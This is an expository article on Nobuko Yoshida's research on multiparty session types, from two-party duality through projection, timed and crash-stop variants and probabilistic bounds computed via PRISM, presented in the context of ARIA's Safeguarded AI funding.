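# Nobuko Yoshida on session types and formal protocols for safeguarded AI

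## Yoshida's career and the problem of programs that communicate

Nobuko Yoshida holds the Christopher Strachey chair of computing at the University of Oxford. She studies concurrency, the theory of programs that run at the same time and affect one another. She is best known for multiparty session types, which she introduced in 2008 with Kohei Honda and Marco Carbone. These types provide a way to check that any number of programs exchanging messages follow an agreed protocol, which specifies who sends what to whom and in what order.

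She came to AI safety through two grants from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. Both are part of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop mathematical guarantees about AI systems. According to the University of Oxford, one project uses a probabilistic version of session types to counteract the uncertainty in how autonomous components behave. The other, which she leads with her colleague Dave Parker, concerns AI in business processes (University of Oxford, 2025). Session types don't describe how an AI model works inside, but ARIA probably funded a protocol theorist because the programme involves many agents working together. Its *Safeguarded AI* page describes fleets of AI agents that model and verify critical systems. From the outside, such a fleet is a set of programs sending each other messages, the kind of system Yoshida had worked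 on for nearly three decades.

### How reasonable programs get stuck

*A Very Gentle Introduction to Multiparty Session Types*, by Yoshida and Gheri, describes three programs that arrange a holiday, one each for a customer, a travel agency and a hotel. The customer sends booking details to the agency, the agency forwards them to the hotel, and the hotel sends an "ok" to the customer.

Now suppose that a cautious programmer wrote the customer's program to wait for the hotel's "ok" before sending the details. The agency is waiting for those details, and the hotel is waiting for the agency, so all three wait forever. No program has crashed or sent a wrong message, and a reader who looked only at the customer's program might well approve of it.

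This is a deadlock, and a system has *deadlock-freedom* if it never stops with a participant (one of the communicating programs) still waiting to communicate. Two other properties matter as much. *Communication safety* means that no participant ever receives a message it cannot handle, such as a price in words where the program expects a number, or a "sold out" notice for which the programmer wrote no code. *Liveness*, a stronger property than deadlock-freedom, means that every participant waiting to communicate eventually does so. Yoshida and Gheri also describe a customer who may ask for a new quote any number of times. If the customer never stops asking, a hotel waiting for the final booking will wait forever, even though messages keep flowing and there is no deadlock.

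Testing can easily miss such faults because each test run follows one order of events, while programs running side by side can interleave their steps in a great many orders. *Model checking* is more thorough. It uses a tool to check automatically whether a property holds for every behaviour that a model of the system allows. This becomes difficult as the system grows, since ten programs with ten internal states each have up to ten billion joint states.

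Session types build on *type checking*, a technique that most programmers already use. A *type* is attached to a piece of a program and specifies what kind of data it handles and what the program may do with that data. Type checking automatically compares the program's text with its types, usually before the program runs, and it is how a compiler catches an attempt to add a number to a surname. It takes less computation than exploring the program's states because it goes through the text only once. The founding idea of session types was to give a type to a whole conversation, so that a compiler could catch an out-of-order message in the same way.

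### A small language for processes

Proving that no program of a certain kind can go wrong requires a language small enough to reason about completely. For concurrent programs, theorists use *process calculi*, tiny mathematical languages that contain little besides communication. The relevant one here is the π-calculus, which Robin Milner, Joachim Parrow and David Walker set out in a 1989 Edinburgh report. Its programs, called processes, can send and receive on channels, run side by side, create new private channels and repeat themselves.

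Pierce, Rémy and Turner (1993), in *A Typed Higher-Order Programming Language Based on the Pi-Calculus*, argued that the calculus, though minimal, made a good basis for real programming languages because data structures, objects and control structures all have simple encodings in it. Part of its power comes from its messages, which in the original calculus are only references to channels, according to lecture slides from the University of Oregon. A process can therefore receive a new channel and use it to communicate with a new partner, so the network changes shape as the program runs.

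A two-line program gives the flavour. It is a simplified form of an example that Honda, Vasconcelos and Kubo, in *Language Primitives and Type Discipline for Structured Communication-Based Programming*, gave in 1998:

```
Process 1:   k![1] ; k?(y) ; P
Process 2:   k?(x) ; k![x+1]
```

Here `k` is a channel that only these two processes share, `!` means send and `?` means receive. Process 1 sends the number 1, waits for an answer, names it `y` and continues as another program `P`. Process 2 receives a number, names it `x` and sends back `x+1`. When the two run together, only one sequence of events is possible. Process 2 receives 1 and sends back 2, and process 1 continues as `P` with `y` equal to 2.

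Honda and colleagues complained that the languages of their day had commands for a single exchange but none for a series of related exchanges, so programmers had to write a long conversation as unrelated messages. They compared this to early Fortran, where programs were sequences of assignments and jumps until structured programming supplied "if" and "while". Their equivalent of these constructs for communication was the *session*, a series of back-and-forth interactions between two parties on its own channel.

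### Matching the two ends of a channel

A *session type* describes which messages a participant sends and receives in a session, in what order and with what kind of data. In the example, process 1 has the type "send a number, receive a number, end", and process 2 has "receive a number, send a number, end". Each is the mirror image of the other, and this mirroring, or *duality*, is the core of the theory for two parties. It goes back to Honda (1993), in *Types for Dyadic Interaction*, a paper written at Keio University in Japan that presented itself as a preliminary study. Honda gave every type a partner, its co-type, and showed that the partner of the partner is always the original. In present-day notation the rules are short:

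```
dual( !S ; T )              =  ?S ; dual(T)
dual( ?S ; T )              =  !S ; dual(T)
dual( ⊕{ a: T1, b: T2 } )   =  &{ a: dual(T1), b: dual(T2) }
dual( &{ a: T1, b: T2 } )   =  ⊕{ a: dual(T1), b: dual(T2) }
dual( end )                 =  end
```

`S` is a kind of data and `T` is the rest of the conversation. The sign ⊕ marks the side that makes a choice, and & marks the side that must be ready for every option. So when one end sends, the other always receives, and when one end chooses an option, the other can handle it.

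Yoshida and Gheri's two-party travel deal, slightly abridged, makes a fuller matching pair:

```
Customer:  !order ; ?quote(number) ;
           ⊕{ accept: !address ; ?date ; end,   reject: end }

Agency:    ?order ; !quote(number) ;
           &{ accept: ?address ; !date ; end,   reject: end }
```

A checker compares each program with its own type and then compares the two types with each other. In Yoshida and Gheri's sample code, the agency quotes 5,000 for Hawaii and the customer turns down anything above 1,000, so the deal falls through. Both programs still pass the check, because the type only requires a number at that point in the conversation and doesn't cover whether the price is fair.

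If process 2 in the earlier example on channel `k` sends its answer twice, its type becomes "receive a number, send a number, send a number, end". The dual of process 1's type has only one send, so process 1 has no matching receive for the extra message, and the checker rejects the pair before anything runs. Mismatched labels can also cause an error. Yoshida and Gheri give an example of a three-party session in which Alice waits for a message with one label while Carol's program sends a message with another. They call such a session stuck, meaning that it has not finished but cannot take another step.

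The 1998 paper defines an error as a state in which two processes try to use the same channel in ways that do not match, or in which three or more try to use it at once. It proves that a program that passes the type check never reaches such a state. The proof relies on *subject reduction*, the property that whatever remains of a well-typed program after one step of running is also well typed. A well-typed program therefore stays well typed as it runs, and no well-typed state contains an error.

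The same paper made the theory much more usable. A 1994 paper by Kaku Takeuchi, Honda and Makoto Kubo had already put sessions into a small programming language. The 1998 paper added sessions that can loop indefinitely and *delegation*, in which a process hands its end of a live session to another process that continues it. A file server can use delegation to pass a client to an idle helper without the client's program having to handle the switch. The award citation in Mobility Reading Group's *Kohei Honda's paper awarded the ETAPS 2019 Test-of-Time Award* (2019) describes delegation as a key advance and says that researchers cite this paper more often than any other as the original reference for session types. The basic vocabulary has hardly changed since. Costa, Mordido and colleagues presented a programming language, FreeST, with the same operators for sending, receiving and choice in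 *The types of dyadic interaction* (March 2026), a talk in tribute to Honda.

### Why pairs are not enough

Matching the types within each pair of programs would not have prevented the failure in the holiday example. The three programs form three pairs, and each pair has its own channel and its own two types.

| Channel | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and agency | Customer sends details | Agency receives details |
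| Agency and hotel | Agency sends details | Hotel receives details |
| Hotel and customer | Hotel sends "ok" | Customer receives "ok" |

Every row matches. The cautious customer, who waits for the "ok" before sending the details, also satisfies both of its types. It sends details on the agency's channel and receives an "ok" on the hotel's channel. Each type fixes the order of events within one channel, but not across channels. Yoshida and Gheri use this case to show that separate two-party types lose the sequencing information that deadlock-freedom depends on.

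The deadlock does not contradict the 1998 theorem, because the theorem's definition of an error does not cover three processes waiting on three different channels. The 1998 paper already included an example with three parties, in which a cash machine has to consult the bank in the middle of a session with a user. The machine has one type for its dealings with the user and another for its dealings with the bank.

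Honda's 1993 paper proved deadlock-freedom for processes with a certain regular structure, and Naoki Kobayashi spent years on type systems that guarantee it for variants of the π-calculus. His 2006 paper won a Test-of-Time award this year, as Luca (2026) notes in *Interview with Naoki Kobayashi, CONCUR 2026 ToT Award recipient*. Yoshida and her co-authors instead began by writing down the whole conversation between the programs.

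### From Keio to the Strachey chair

Yoshida took her first two degrees at Keio, in 1992 and 1994, so she was a student there when Honda published his paper on two-party types from the same university. She received her doctorate jointly from Keio and Manchester in 1996, supervised by Mario Tokoro and Cliff Jones. Her thesis was on the behavioural semantics of concurrent calculi, roughly the study of what a concurrent program's behaviour is and when two programs behave the same way. In the same year she published "Graph Types for Monadic Mobile Processes", a paper on types for the π-calculus that Honda and colleagues cited in 1998.

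Some of her early work on session types corrected existing systems. By the mid-2000s researchers had noticed that several published systems did not satisfy the basic theorems that were supposed to justify them. Vasconcelos and Yoshida (2006), in *Language Primitives and Type Discipline for Structured Communication-Based Programming*, a report that reuses the title of the 1998 paper, set out a corrected system with full proofs. These errors matter whenever someone offers a type system as a guarantee, because the check on a program is automatic, but the theorem behind the check was, in those years, proved by hand and could be wrong.

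The paper that made Yoshida's name, *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types* (Honda, Yoshida and Carbone, 2008), appeared two years later at POPL, a leading conference on programming languages. It extended the two-party theory to any number of participants by starting from a single description of the whole protocol. In 2018 it received POPL's Most Influential Paper award, which goes each year to a paper from ten years earlier. The citation, reproduced in Mobility Reading Group's *POPL 2008 Most Influential Paper Award* (2018), credits the paper with preventing deadlock as well as communication errors, and mentions its influence on software contracts, runtime verification and hardware specification. By then Yoshida was a professor at Imperial College London.

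A later paper, which she wrote in 2014 with Tzu-Chun Chen and Mariangiola Dezani-Ciancaglini, won a similar ten-year award in 2024. It deals with subtyping, the rules for when one program can safely replace another in a session. According to University of Oxford's *Most Influential Paper Award highlights continuing impact of Professor’s research*, it studies when those rules are precise, meaning both sound (they allow only safe substitutions) and complete (they allow all safe substitutions).

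She moved to Oxford on 1 October 2022 to take the Strachey Chair, whose two earlier holders were Tony Hoare and Samson Abramsky (University of Oxford, *Welcome to our new Strachey Chair, Professor Nobuko Yoshida*). Hoare had also taught her supervisor, Jones. She now heads the department's research theme on programming languages. AI is a small part of her group's work. Mobility Reading Group's *Research Grants* page lists projects on distributed systems, simulating quantum computers and making internet-connected devices last longer, along with POST, a fellowship project on protocols and session types running from April 2020 to March 2027.

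## Multiparty session types: from a shared protocol to a check on each program

The 2008 method of Honda, Yoshida and Carbone starts from a *global type*, which describes the whole protocol as an outside observer would see it. *Projection* then derives a *local type* for each participant, covering only the messages that participant sends or receives. A type checker compares each program with its own local type, independently of the other programs. If every program passes, the whole system is communication-safe and deadlock-free.

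### The calculator protocol

Junge, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types*, use a small calculator service as an example. Their calculator sometimes produces errors, but the basic method is easier to follow without them. A user (`u`) sends a number to a server (`s`), the server forwards it to a calculator (`c`), the calculator sends an answer straight to the user, and the loop repeats. The global type is:

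```
G  =  μt.  u → s : number(int) ;
           s → c : number(int) ;
           c → u : answer(int) ;  t
```

The arrow points from sender to receiver, `number` and `answer` are message labels, and `int` means the message carries an integer. The sign `μt` marks the start of a loop, and the `t` at the end jumps back to it.

Projection goes through these lines once for each participant. A line in which the participant is the sender becomes a send, and a line in which it is the receiver becomes a receive. Projection skips any line that does not involve the participant. The results are:

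```
User:        μt.  s!number(int) ;  c?answer(int) ;  t
Server:      μt.  u?number(int) ;  c!number(int) ;  t
Calculator:  μt.  s?number(int) ;  u!answer(int) ;  t
```

Unlike two-party types, these types name the partner in every exchange, so one local type fixes the order of a participant's dealings with everybody else. Suppose the user's programmer makes the same mistake as the cautious customer in the holiday example, and waits for an answer before sending a number. The program's actual type is then:

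```
User (faulty):  μt.  c?answer(int) ;  s!number(int) ;  t
```

Now the user waits for the calculator, the calculator for the server, and the server for the user. Comparing the two ends of each channel would again reveal no error. The multiparty check fails at the user program's first action, because the projected type requires the program to send to the server first, but it starts by waiting to receive from the calculator. The checker can reject the user program before anyone has written the other two.

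A program doesn't have to match its local type exactly. The subtyping rules let it accept more kinds of message than the type requires and choose among fewer kinds to send. Hou, Yoshida and Kuhn (2024), in *Less is More Revisited*, illustrate this with OAuth 2.0, a common login protocol in which a service tells a client program either to log in or to cancel. A service that always cancels would be useless, but it passes the check because it never sends the client anything unexpected.

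### When a participant misses the choice

Some global types have no projection. Suppose the user may either send a number or stop:

```
u → s : { number(int) :  s → c : number(int) ; c → u : answer(int) ; t
          stop        :  end }
```

After `stop` the calculator should finish, but nobody has told it so. Its view of the first branch is "receive a number, send an answer, loop", and its view of the second is "end". Projection has to combine the two views into one local type, a step called *merging*, and no single type fits both. The repair is to have the server pass the news on, by changing the second branch to `s → c : stop ; end`. The calculator's local type then exists:

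```
Calculator:  μt.  s & { number(int) : u!answer(int) ; t ,   stop : end }
```

The 2008 paper used *plain merging*, which requires a participant outside the choice to behave identically in every branch. Plain merging would reject even the repaired protocol, because the calculator receives `number` in one branch and `stop` in the other. Later work by Yoshida and others introduced *full merging*, which combines different incoming messages from the same sender into one list. Full merging still fails if a participant who hasn't been told the choice must send a message that depends on it. In an example from Hou and colleagues, Alice sends Bob either a greeting or a farewell, and Carol must then send Alice the other one. Carol has received no message, so she cannot tell which to send.

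Projection can fail even when the protocol is good. *A Synthetic Reconstruction of Multiparty Session Types (with Appendix)* (2025) distinguishes the global types for which suitable local types exist from those for which projection can construct them. Pischke and Yoshida (2026), in *Top-down = Bottom-up*, count four projection algorithms in the literature and note that those that need less computation tend to accept fewer programs.

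### From one step to a whole run

The check happens before the programs run, and subject reduction ensures that its result still holds as they exchange messages. In the two-party theory of 1998, subject reduction meant that a well-typed program stays well typed after each step.

With many participants the statement needs more care. The local types change as messages pass: once the user has sent a number, what remains of its type begins with receiving an answer. It would be too strong to require that the system keep its original types. But it would be too weak to require only that it have some types after each step, since those might clash with one another. The theorem therefore includes an *invariant*, a property φ of the whole collection of local types that every step preserves:

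```
If    P has types Δ,  Δ satisfies φ,  and P → P′,
then  P′ has some types Δ′,  and Δ′ satisfies φ.
```

`P` is the system of programs, `Δ` the collection of local types, and `→` a single step. The theorem covers one step, so applying it repeatedly covers a run of any length. If φ rules out every collection of types in which a receiver cannot handle an incoming message, no run reaches such an error.

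Proving freedom from deadlock requires a second theorem, *session fidelity*, which gives the reverse guarantee that the programs can take a step whenever the local types allow one. So until the protocol ends, some message can still pass. This holds for a single session in which each program plays one role. Hou, Lagaillardie and Yoshida point out in *Fearless Asynchronous Communications with Timed Multiparty Session Protocols* (2024) that well-typed programs taking part in several sessions at once can still deadlock across them.

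For about a decade, proofs of subject reduction relied on an invariant called *consistency*. It says that if we keep only the interactions between any two participants, their two halves should mirror each other, as in the two-party theory. This works with plain merging, but several papers used it with full merging, where it can fail. In the repaired calculator protocol, for example, a message to the server determines whether an answer passes between the user and the calculator. The pairwise view leaves out that message, so the two halves are undefined even though the protocol runs correctly.

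In *Less Is More*, Scalas and Yoshida (2019) exposed the mistake, which affected some of Yoshida's own papers. Other researchers then described the top-down results as broken or unsound. Hou and colleagues answer that the theorem and the projection algorithm were correct and only the proofs were wrong. Their repair, which extends an earlier paper by Yoshida and Hou, replaces consistency with an invariant called *association*. A collection of local types is associated with a global type if each local type is a subtype of the corresponding projection.

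The calculator shows why requiring an exact match would be too strict. After the user has sent a number, the rest of the global type requires the calculator to accept only `number`, but its local type still lists `stop`. The local type is no longer the exact projection, but it is a subtype of the projection because it accepts everything required and more. Hou and colleagues prove that every step preserves association, and that association implies communication safety, deadlock-freedom and liveness.

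They also correct the 2019 paper's definition of liveness, which a program could satisfy even if it was unable to communicate. Peer reviewers missed each of these errors. Computer-checked proofs are a better safeguard, and Pischke and Yoshida list several for both the top-down theory and its main alternative.

### Starting from the local types

That alternative is the *bottom-up* method, which Scalas and Yoshida proposed in the same 2019 paper, *Less is more*. It starts from the local types, which a programmer can write or a tool can infer from the programs, and uses a model checker to explore every way they can interact. It requires neither a global type nor the mirroring of two-party types. If each message passes directly from sender to receiver, the three types in the original calculator protocol have only three joint states, with one possible message in each, so exploring them takes very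 little work.

With the faulty user, the model checker reports a deadlock at the starting state, where no message can pass and no participant has finished. The three types still satisfy communication safety, because no wrong message ever arrives. With the bottom-up method, an engineer can check for one property without the other, whereas the top-down method guarantees all of them or rejects the program.

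This flexibility makes checking harder. According to Pischke and Yoshida, checking safety, deadlock-freedom or liveness bottom-up is PSPACE-complete when messages pass directly, which in practice means that the work can grow exponentially with the size of the types. If messages wait in queues of unlimited length, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case. They report that, for direct messages, the work of projection and subtyping grows at most polynomially with the size of the types. The top-down method also provides a description of the protocol that people can read, though someone has to write it first.

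In July 2026, Pischke and Yoshida proved that for live systems the two methods accept exactly the same programs, given three conditions. Until then, researchers generally believed that the bottom-up method accepted more correct programs. The first condition is that the type checker must use the most permissive safe form of subtyping. The second is that the global type must be *balanced*, meaning roughly that no participant still due to act can be put off forever. The third is that projection must use the most powerful of the four algorithms, which also requires the most computation.

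Their proof includes an algorithm that builds a global type from any collection of live local types. They demonstrate it on a program that estimates π. A manager sends random numbers to two workers, and a reducer collects the results and decides when to stop. The manager can also receive a `crash` message, but the reducer never sends one. The algorithm leaves that message out of the global type, and the manager's program still passes the check because of subtyping.

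The bottom-up method is still broader in that it can also give types to systems that may deadlock or run forever, as Junge and colleagues note. This is useful for studying how often a system fails.

### Deadlines

The basic theory treats an answer that arrives next year as no worse than one that arrives at once. In 2014 Laura Bocchi, Weizhen Yang and Yoshida added time to multiparty session types. Each participant has a clock that it alone can read and reset, and each send and receive has a time window. For a single round of the calculator protocol, with all clocks starting at zero, the last line might become:

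```
c → u : answer(int)   { 2 ≤ Cc ≤ 5 ;   5 ≤ Cu ≤ 6 }
```

The calculator must send its answer between seconds 2 and 5 on its clock `Cc`, and the user must receive it between seconds 5 and 6 on its clock `Cu`. Projection gives each participant its own time window.

Deadlines can contradict each other. If the protocol also allowed the server to forward the number as late as second 7, a run could meet every deadline up to then and still leave the calculator no permitted time to answer. The 2014 theory therefore requires *feasibility*, which means that every partial run the deadlines allow can still finish within them. It also requires *wait-freedom*, which means that a receiver never has to wait for a sender that keeps to its window. The windows above are wait-free because the user's opens only when the calculator's closes, but this leaves an answer sent at second 2 unread for three seconds.

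Hou and Lagaillardie consider these conditions impractical and drop both. Their system lets participants miss deadlines and controls what happens next. In one example, a satellite sends data between 6.5 and 6.9 time units, while a server listens only between 6 and 6.3. The server times out, the system notifies every participant, and the whole session ends. This is deadlock-free under the theory because nobody is left waiting, but the data never arrive. The theorem would also hold for a calculator that always missed its deadline. Hou and Lagaillardie leave automatic recovery from timeouts to future work.

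The tool MultiCrustyᵀ generates types for the programming language Rust from a timed global protocol. The Rust compiler then rejects a program that swaps a send and a receive or sends the wrong kind of data. Missed deadlines and participants that skip the protocol altogether show up only while the program runs. Code that skips the protocol still compiles because the system allows a program to abandon a session early, and the other participants treat a program that does so as having failed.

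Hou and Lagaillardie compared the tool with an untimed predecessor on two artificial protocols, each with two to eight participants. When participants passed a message around a ring, the untimed version ran 15% faster with two participants and 5% faster with eight. When every participant sent a message to every other, the timed version was less than 1% slower with two and 15% slower with eight. They also tested thirteen protocols that were more realistic, including one for a car key whose exchanges must finish within 100 milliseconds. These took on average about 1.75% longer to compile and ran in milliseconds. Hou and Lagaillardie call this overhead negligible, which is fair for systems of this size, but in the all-to-all test the gap widened with each added participant, and the tests stopped at eight.

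### Crashes

Basic session types also assume that every participant keeps running. *Crash-stop* types cover participants that halt and never return. A top-down version appears in *Crash-Stop Failures in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types* (2023). It adds a special `crash` label to the messages that a receiver must be ready for, and a type called `stop` for a participant that has crashed. If only the calculator can fail, the local types of the other two might be:

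```
User:    μt.  s!number(int) ;  c & { answer(int) : t ,   crash : s!quit ; end }
Server:  μt.  u & { number(int) : c!number(int) ; t ,   quit : end }
```

The `crash` message represents the user's discovery that the calculator has crashed; no participant sends it. The user then tells the server to quit. Otherwise, the server would wait forever for another number.

If any participant may crash at any moment, the number of cases grows quickly. In *Generalised Multiparty Session Types with Crash-Stop Failures (Technical Report)*, Barwell, Scalas, Yoshida et al. (2022) warn that it is difficult to write programs that handle them all. Their bottom-up system lets the designer declare some participants reliable and uses model checking to look for unhandled crashes in the rest. The guarantee therefore depends on the participants declared reliable not crashing. Crash-stop types also don't cover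 a participant that keeps running but sends the wrong messages.

### Scribble and runtime monitors

Engineers write global types in Scribble, a protocol language that looks more like ordinary code. The calculator protocol comes out roughly as follows:

```
global protocol Calculator(role User, role Server, role Calc) {
  rec Loop {
    Number(int) from User to Server;
    Number(int) from Server to Calc;
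    Answer(int) from Calc to User;
    continue Loop;
  }
}
```

Tools project this text and generate code or types for a particular programming language. One of them, Teatrino, produces Scala programs that handle crashes. Hou and colleagues count more than 25 languages and tools that use multiparty session types in some form.

There is less evidence of industrial use. The public record of *Turtles*, a UKRI grant that Yoshida led, describes Scribble as a language maintained by the software company Red Hat, which develops it jointly with her group. It also describes the group's tools as prototypes that Red Hat had yet to integrate into its existing projects.

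The record also lists monitoring software for the Ocean Observatories Initiative, an American network of ocean sensors. A *runtime monitor* checks a program's messages against its local type as the program runs. It doesn't need the code, so it is useful where nobody can type-check the program because the source is unavailable or the language has no suitable checker. A monitor for the calculator's user would at first let the program send only a number to the server. If the program then sent a second number before the first answer arrived, the monitor would flag or block it.

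A monitor cannot guarantee in advance that a program will follow the protocol. It catches a violation only when it happens, and it cannot make a silent program send the message that others are waiting for, so it can enforce communication safety but not liveness. Monitoring also takes time while the system runs. Hou and Lagaillardie criticise an earlier Python monitor for timed protocols because its checks were slow and could cause it to reject valid messages, though they were promoting a rival approach that does more checking at compile time.

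## Adding probability: how likely is a protocol to succeed?

The guarantees described so far are all or nothing. This works well when the only faults are programming mistakes, which a programmer can fix before running the check again, but less well when a component sometimes fails whatever the programmer does, such as a sensor, a wireless link or a program that makes random choices. If one such failure can leave a participant waiting forever, the protocol isn't deadlock-free, whether the failure occurs in every second run or in one run in a billion.

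An all-or-nothing check can also reject a protocol because of a run that will never happen in practice. In the full version of the calculator protocol by Junge and colleagues, the calculator sometimes fails on large numbers. It then sends an `error` message to the server, which sends the same number again. The calculator could fail every time and leave the user waiting forever, so the protocol is not live. But if each attempt fails with probability 0.2, the probability of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million, and the probability of endless failures is zero.

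### Earlier probabilistic session types

In 2020 Omar Inverso and colleagues added probabilities to two-party sessions. They analysed the sessions as Markov chains, models in which every step is random with a known probability, and bounded the chance that a session ends successfully. NomosPro, a language that Ankush Das, Di Wang and Jan Hoffmann presented in 2023, also bounds the expected resource use of a computation. Both systems required each probability to be a fixed number. *Probabilistic Refinement Session Types* (Fu, Das and Gaboardi, 2025) allows symbols instead, so one analysis can cover many values.

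For multiparty protocols, Bogdan Aman and Gabriel Ciobanu attached ranges of probabilities to the choices in a global type, and Kuhn also worked with ranges in *Top-Down Multiparty Session Types*, an Oxford master's thesis. Blechschmidt (2025), in *Compositional Interface Refinement Through Subtyping in Probabilistic Session Types*, used "refinement" in another sense, to mean replacing one participant with several that together behave the same way. In Blechschmidt's example, a judge and a defendant can replace a court that convicts in 35% of cases if the defendant offers a weak defence half the time and the judge convicts in 70% of those cases. Every well-typed program in this system is certain to be deadlock-free, and Blechschmidt left deadlock-freedom with a bounded probability to future work.

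### Programs that flip coins

In November 2026 Junge and colleagues, who include Yoshida and Parker, published a system that computes such bounds, with ARIA among the funders. They use the bottom-up method because it can give types to systems that may deadlock. Their programs have one new construct, `flip(p)`, which continues in one way with probability p and in another way otherwise. The calculator's program is roughly:

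```
repeat:  s?number(x) ;
         if x < 256  then  u!answer(x+1)
         else  flip(0.8) { heads: u!answer(x+1)  |  tails: s!error(x) }
```

The user starts with the number 1 and sends each answer back as the next number. The first 255 rounds therefore always succeed, and after that every attempt depends on a coin flip.

No algorithm can analyse every such program directly, even just to establish communication safety. The proof uses Minsky machines, which have two counters and instructions for adding one, subtracting one, testing for zero and halting. These machines can compute anything that an ordinary computer can, and no algorithm can decide in every case whether one will halt. Junge and colleagues turn each machine into a session with two participants. A controller carries out the instructions, and a memory sends back the current values after each one. When the machine halts, the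 controller sends `stop`, which the memory cannot handle. The session is therefore unsafe exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that decided safety for every session would also decide halting.

Type checking avoids this problem by ignoring the values in messages. It always finishes, but it rejects some programs that would never go wrong. A controller with a `stop` instruction fails the check even if the machine never reaches that instruction.

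### From programs to types

Since the types do not track values, they cannot settle whether `x` is below 256. Nor is there a sensible probability to put on the test, because the result depends on what the user sends. The type checker therefore turns the `if` into a choice with no probability attached, marked Σ, and keeps the probabilities that come from flips:

```
Calculator:  μt.  s?number(int) ;
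             Σ {  u!answer(int) ; t ,
                  ⊕{ 0.8: u!answer(int) ; t ,   0.2: s!error(int) ; t }  }
```

The message goes to either the user or the server, depending on the outcome of the flip. Earlier probabilistic systems for multiparty protocols did not combine this freedom to vary the recipient with choices that have no assigned probability.

To type a flip, the checker has to combine the types of its two outcomes. Junge and colleagues call this merging too, although it differs from the merging used in projection. Their example is a server that is equally likely to be healthy or degraded. A healthy server acknowledges a request with probability 0.9 and then sends `high`, while a degraded one does so with probability 0.5 and then sends `low`:

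```
Healthy:    ⊕{ 0.9: ok ; high ,   0.1: err }
Degraded:   ⊕{ 0.5: ok ; low ,    0.5: err }
Merged:     ⊕{ 0.7: ok ; Σ{ high , low } ,   0.3: err }
```

The probability of `ok` is the weighted average, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. After an `ok`, the server is healthy with probability 0.45 / 0.7, or about 0.64, but the merged type leaves the choice between `high` and `low` open. Merging loses some information, but the type systems of Das and colleagues and of Fu and colleagues could not merge these two types. If the two outcomes involve receiving messages instead of sending them, the merged type keeps only messages that both can handle, because the other participants cannot see which outcome occurred.

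### The worst scheduler

Together, the local types form a *Markov decision process*, a model in which some steps are random with known probabilities and others are choices with no assigned probability. Each state records every participant's current position in its type. Each type has finitely many positions, so the model is finite even when the program has infinitely many states.

Some of the choices come from tests on data, like the calculator's `if`. Others concern which participant acts first. Suppose P can receive a message from either Q or R. If Q goes first, it sends `go` and the protocol repeats. If R goes first, it sends `stop` with probability 0.5, in which case P and R both quit and Q waits forever. The probability of deadlock depends on the order of events as well as on R's random choice.

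A *scheduler* is a rule that settles every such choice, possibly using the whole history of the run. Under a given scheduler, every step has a probability, and the probability of a finite run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Junge and colleagues consider only *fair* schedulers. Under a fair scheduler, with probability 1, two participants who keep being ready to exchange a message eventually exchange it. An unfair scheduler could break liveness by never letting a participant act. Fairness does not restrict how the scheduler settles the tests on data, so a fair scheduler may pick the worst option every time.

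Two quantities describe the types Δ of a system:

```
DF(Δ)    =  1 − the highest probability of deadlock under any fair scheduler
Live(Δ)  =  the lowest probability of a live run under any fair scheduler
```

With the same two quantities for the system of programs M, the main theorems are:

```
If M has types Δ, then   DF(Δ) ≤ DF(M)   and   Live(Δ) ≤ Live(M).
```

However the tests in the real programs turn out, some scheduler resolves the corresponding choices in the same way, so the worst scheduler gives a lower bound for the programs. If the types are deadlock-free or live, in the ordinary sense of those terms, the programs are too.

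The proof requires a new version of subject reduction. Merging already combines the outcomes of each coin flip in the types, so the types have no separate step that corresponds to the flip. The theorem instead considers both outcomes together and shows that merging their types gives a subtype of the original. Communication safety is still absolute, meaning that a well-typed system never reaches an error, whatever the results of the flips.

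### A counter that may get stuck

In one of the paper's examples, a worker moves a counter up or down and changes direction depending on its own state. Each switch down causes a deadlock with probability 0.1, and each switch up ends the session successfully with probability 0.2. The counter has no upper limit, so the program has infinitely many states. The types omit the counter's value and let the scheduler choose when to switch.

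A scheduler that never switched direction would never cause a deadlock, so the worst one keeps switching. Let x be the probability of deadlock under that scheduler when the next switch is down. The switch causes a deadlock at once with probability 0.1. Otherwise the worker later switches up, and with probability 0.8 the session continues and the worker is back where it started:

```
x  =  0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × x
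x  =  0.1 / 0.28  =  5/14
```

The system is therefore deadlock-free with probability at least 9/14, or about 0.64, the bound Junge and colleagues report. If the first switch were up, the bound would rise to 5/7, because a fifth of the runs would end successfully before any risk of deadlock.

### Live with probability 1

For the calculator, the worst scheduler treats every number as large, so each attempt depends on a flip. Even then, the probability of failing forever is zero, so the protocol is *almost surely* live, meaning that a run is live with probability 1.

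This result holds only if each retry is a new flip. A real calculator with a bug affecting one particular number would fail on that number every time, so retrying would not help. The flip construct does not rule out modelling such a bug, but the modeller has to know about it.

Junge and colleagues also analyse a less reliable calculator. Errors still occur with probability 0.2, but only half of them lead to a retry. With probability 0.05, the error is critical, and the server and calculator quit while the user waits. Also with probability 0.05, the calculator loses its connection to the server and may never regain it. However, each time the server handles a number, it has a 0.1 chance of upgrading the calculator to a version that never fails.

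This protocol is deadlock-free with probability at least 0.69 and live with probability at least 0.526. Each bound assumes the worst-case scheduler for that property. For liveness, that scheduler never lets a lost connection recover, so the user waits while the other two exchange `retry` messages. For deadlock-freedom, it restores the connection, which gives the calculator another chance to make a critical error. Without the upgrade, both bounds would fall to zero, since even a small risk in every round becomes a certainty if the rounds never end.

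### Translation to PRISM

PRISM, which Parker developed with Marta Kwiatkowska and Gethin Norman, is a model checker for probabilistic systems. It handles several kinds of model, and the PRISM benchmark suite includes Markov decision processes alongside Markov chains, timed models and games. Marco Carbone, who introduced multiparty session types with Yoshida and Honda, had already connected it to protocol descriptions. Carbone and Veschetti (2025), in *A Probabilistic Choreography Language for PRISM*, describe a language for writing a system's interactions from a global viewpoint and translating them into PRISM. Junge and colleagues start from local types and turn each participant into a separate PRISM module. With simplified names, the calculator becomes:

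```
module calculator
  c : [0..6] init 0;
  [s_c_number]  c=0 -> 1:(c'=1);
  [c_choose]    c=1 -> 1:(c'=2);
  [c_choose]    c=1 -> 1:(c'=3);
  [c_flip]      c=3 -> 0.8:(c'=4) + 0.2:(c'=5);
  [c_u_answer]  c=2 -> 1:(c'=0);
  [c_u_answer]  c=4 -> 1:(c'=0);
  [c_s_error]   c=5 -> 1:(c'=0);
endmodule
```

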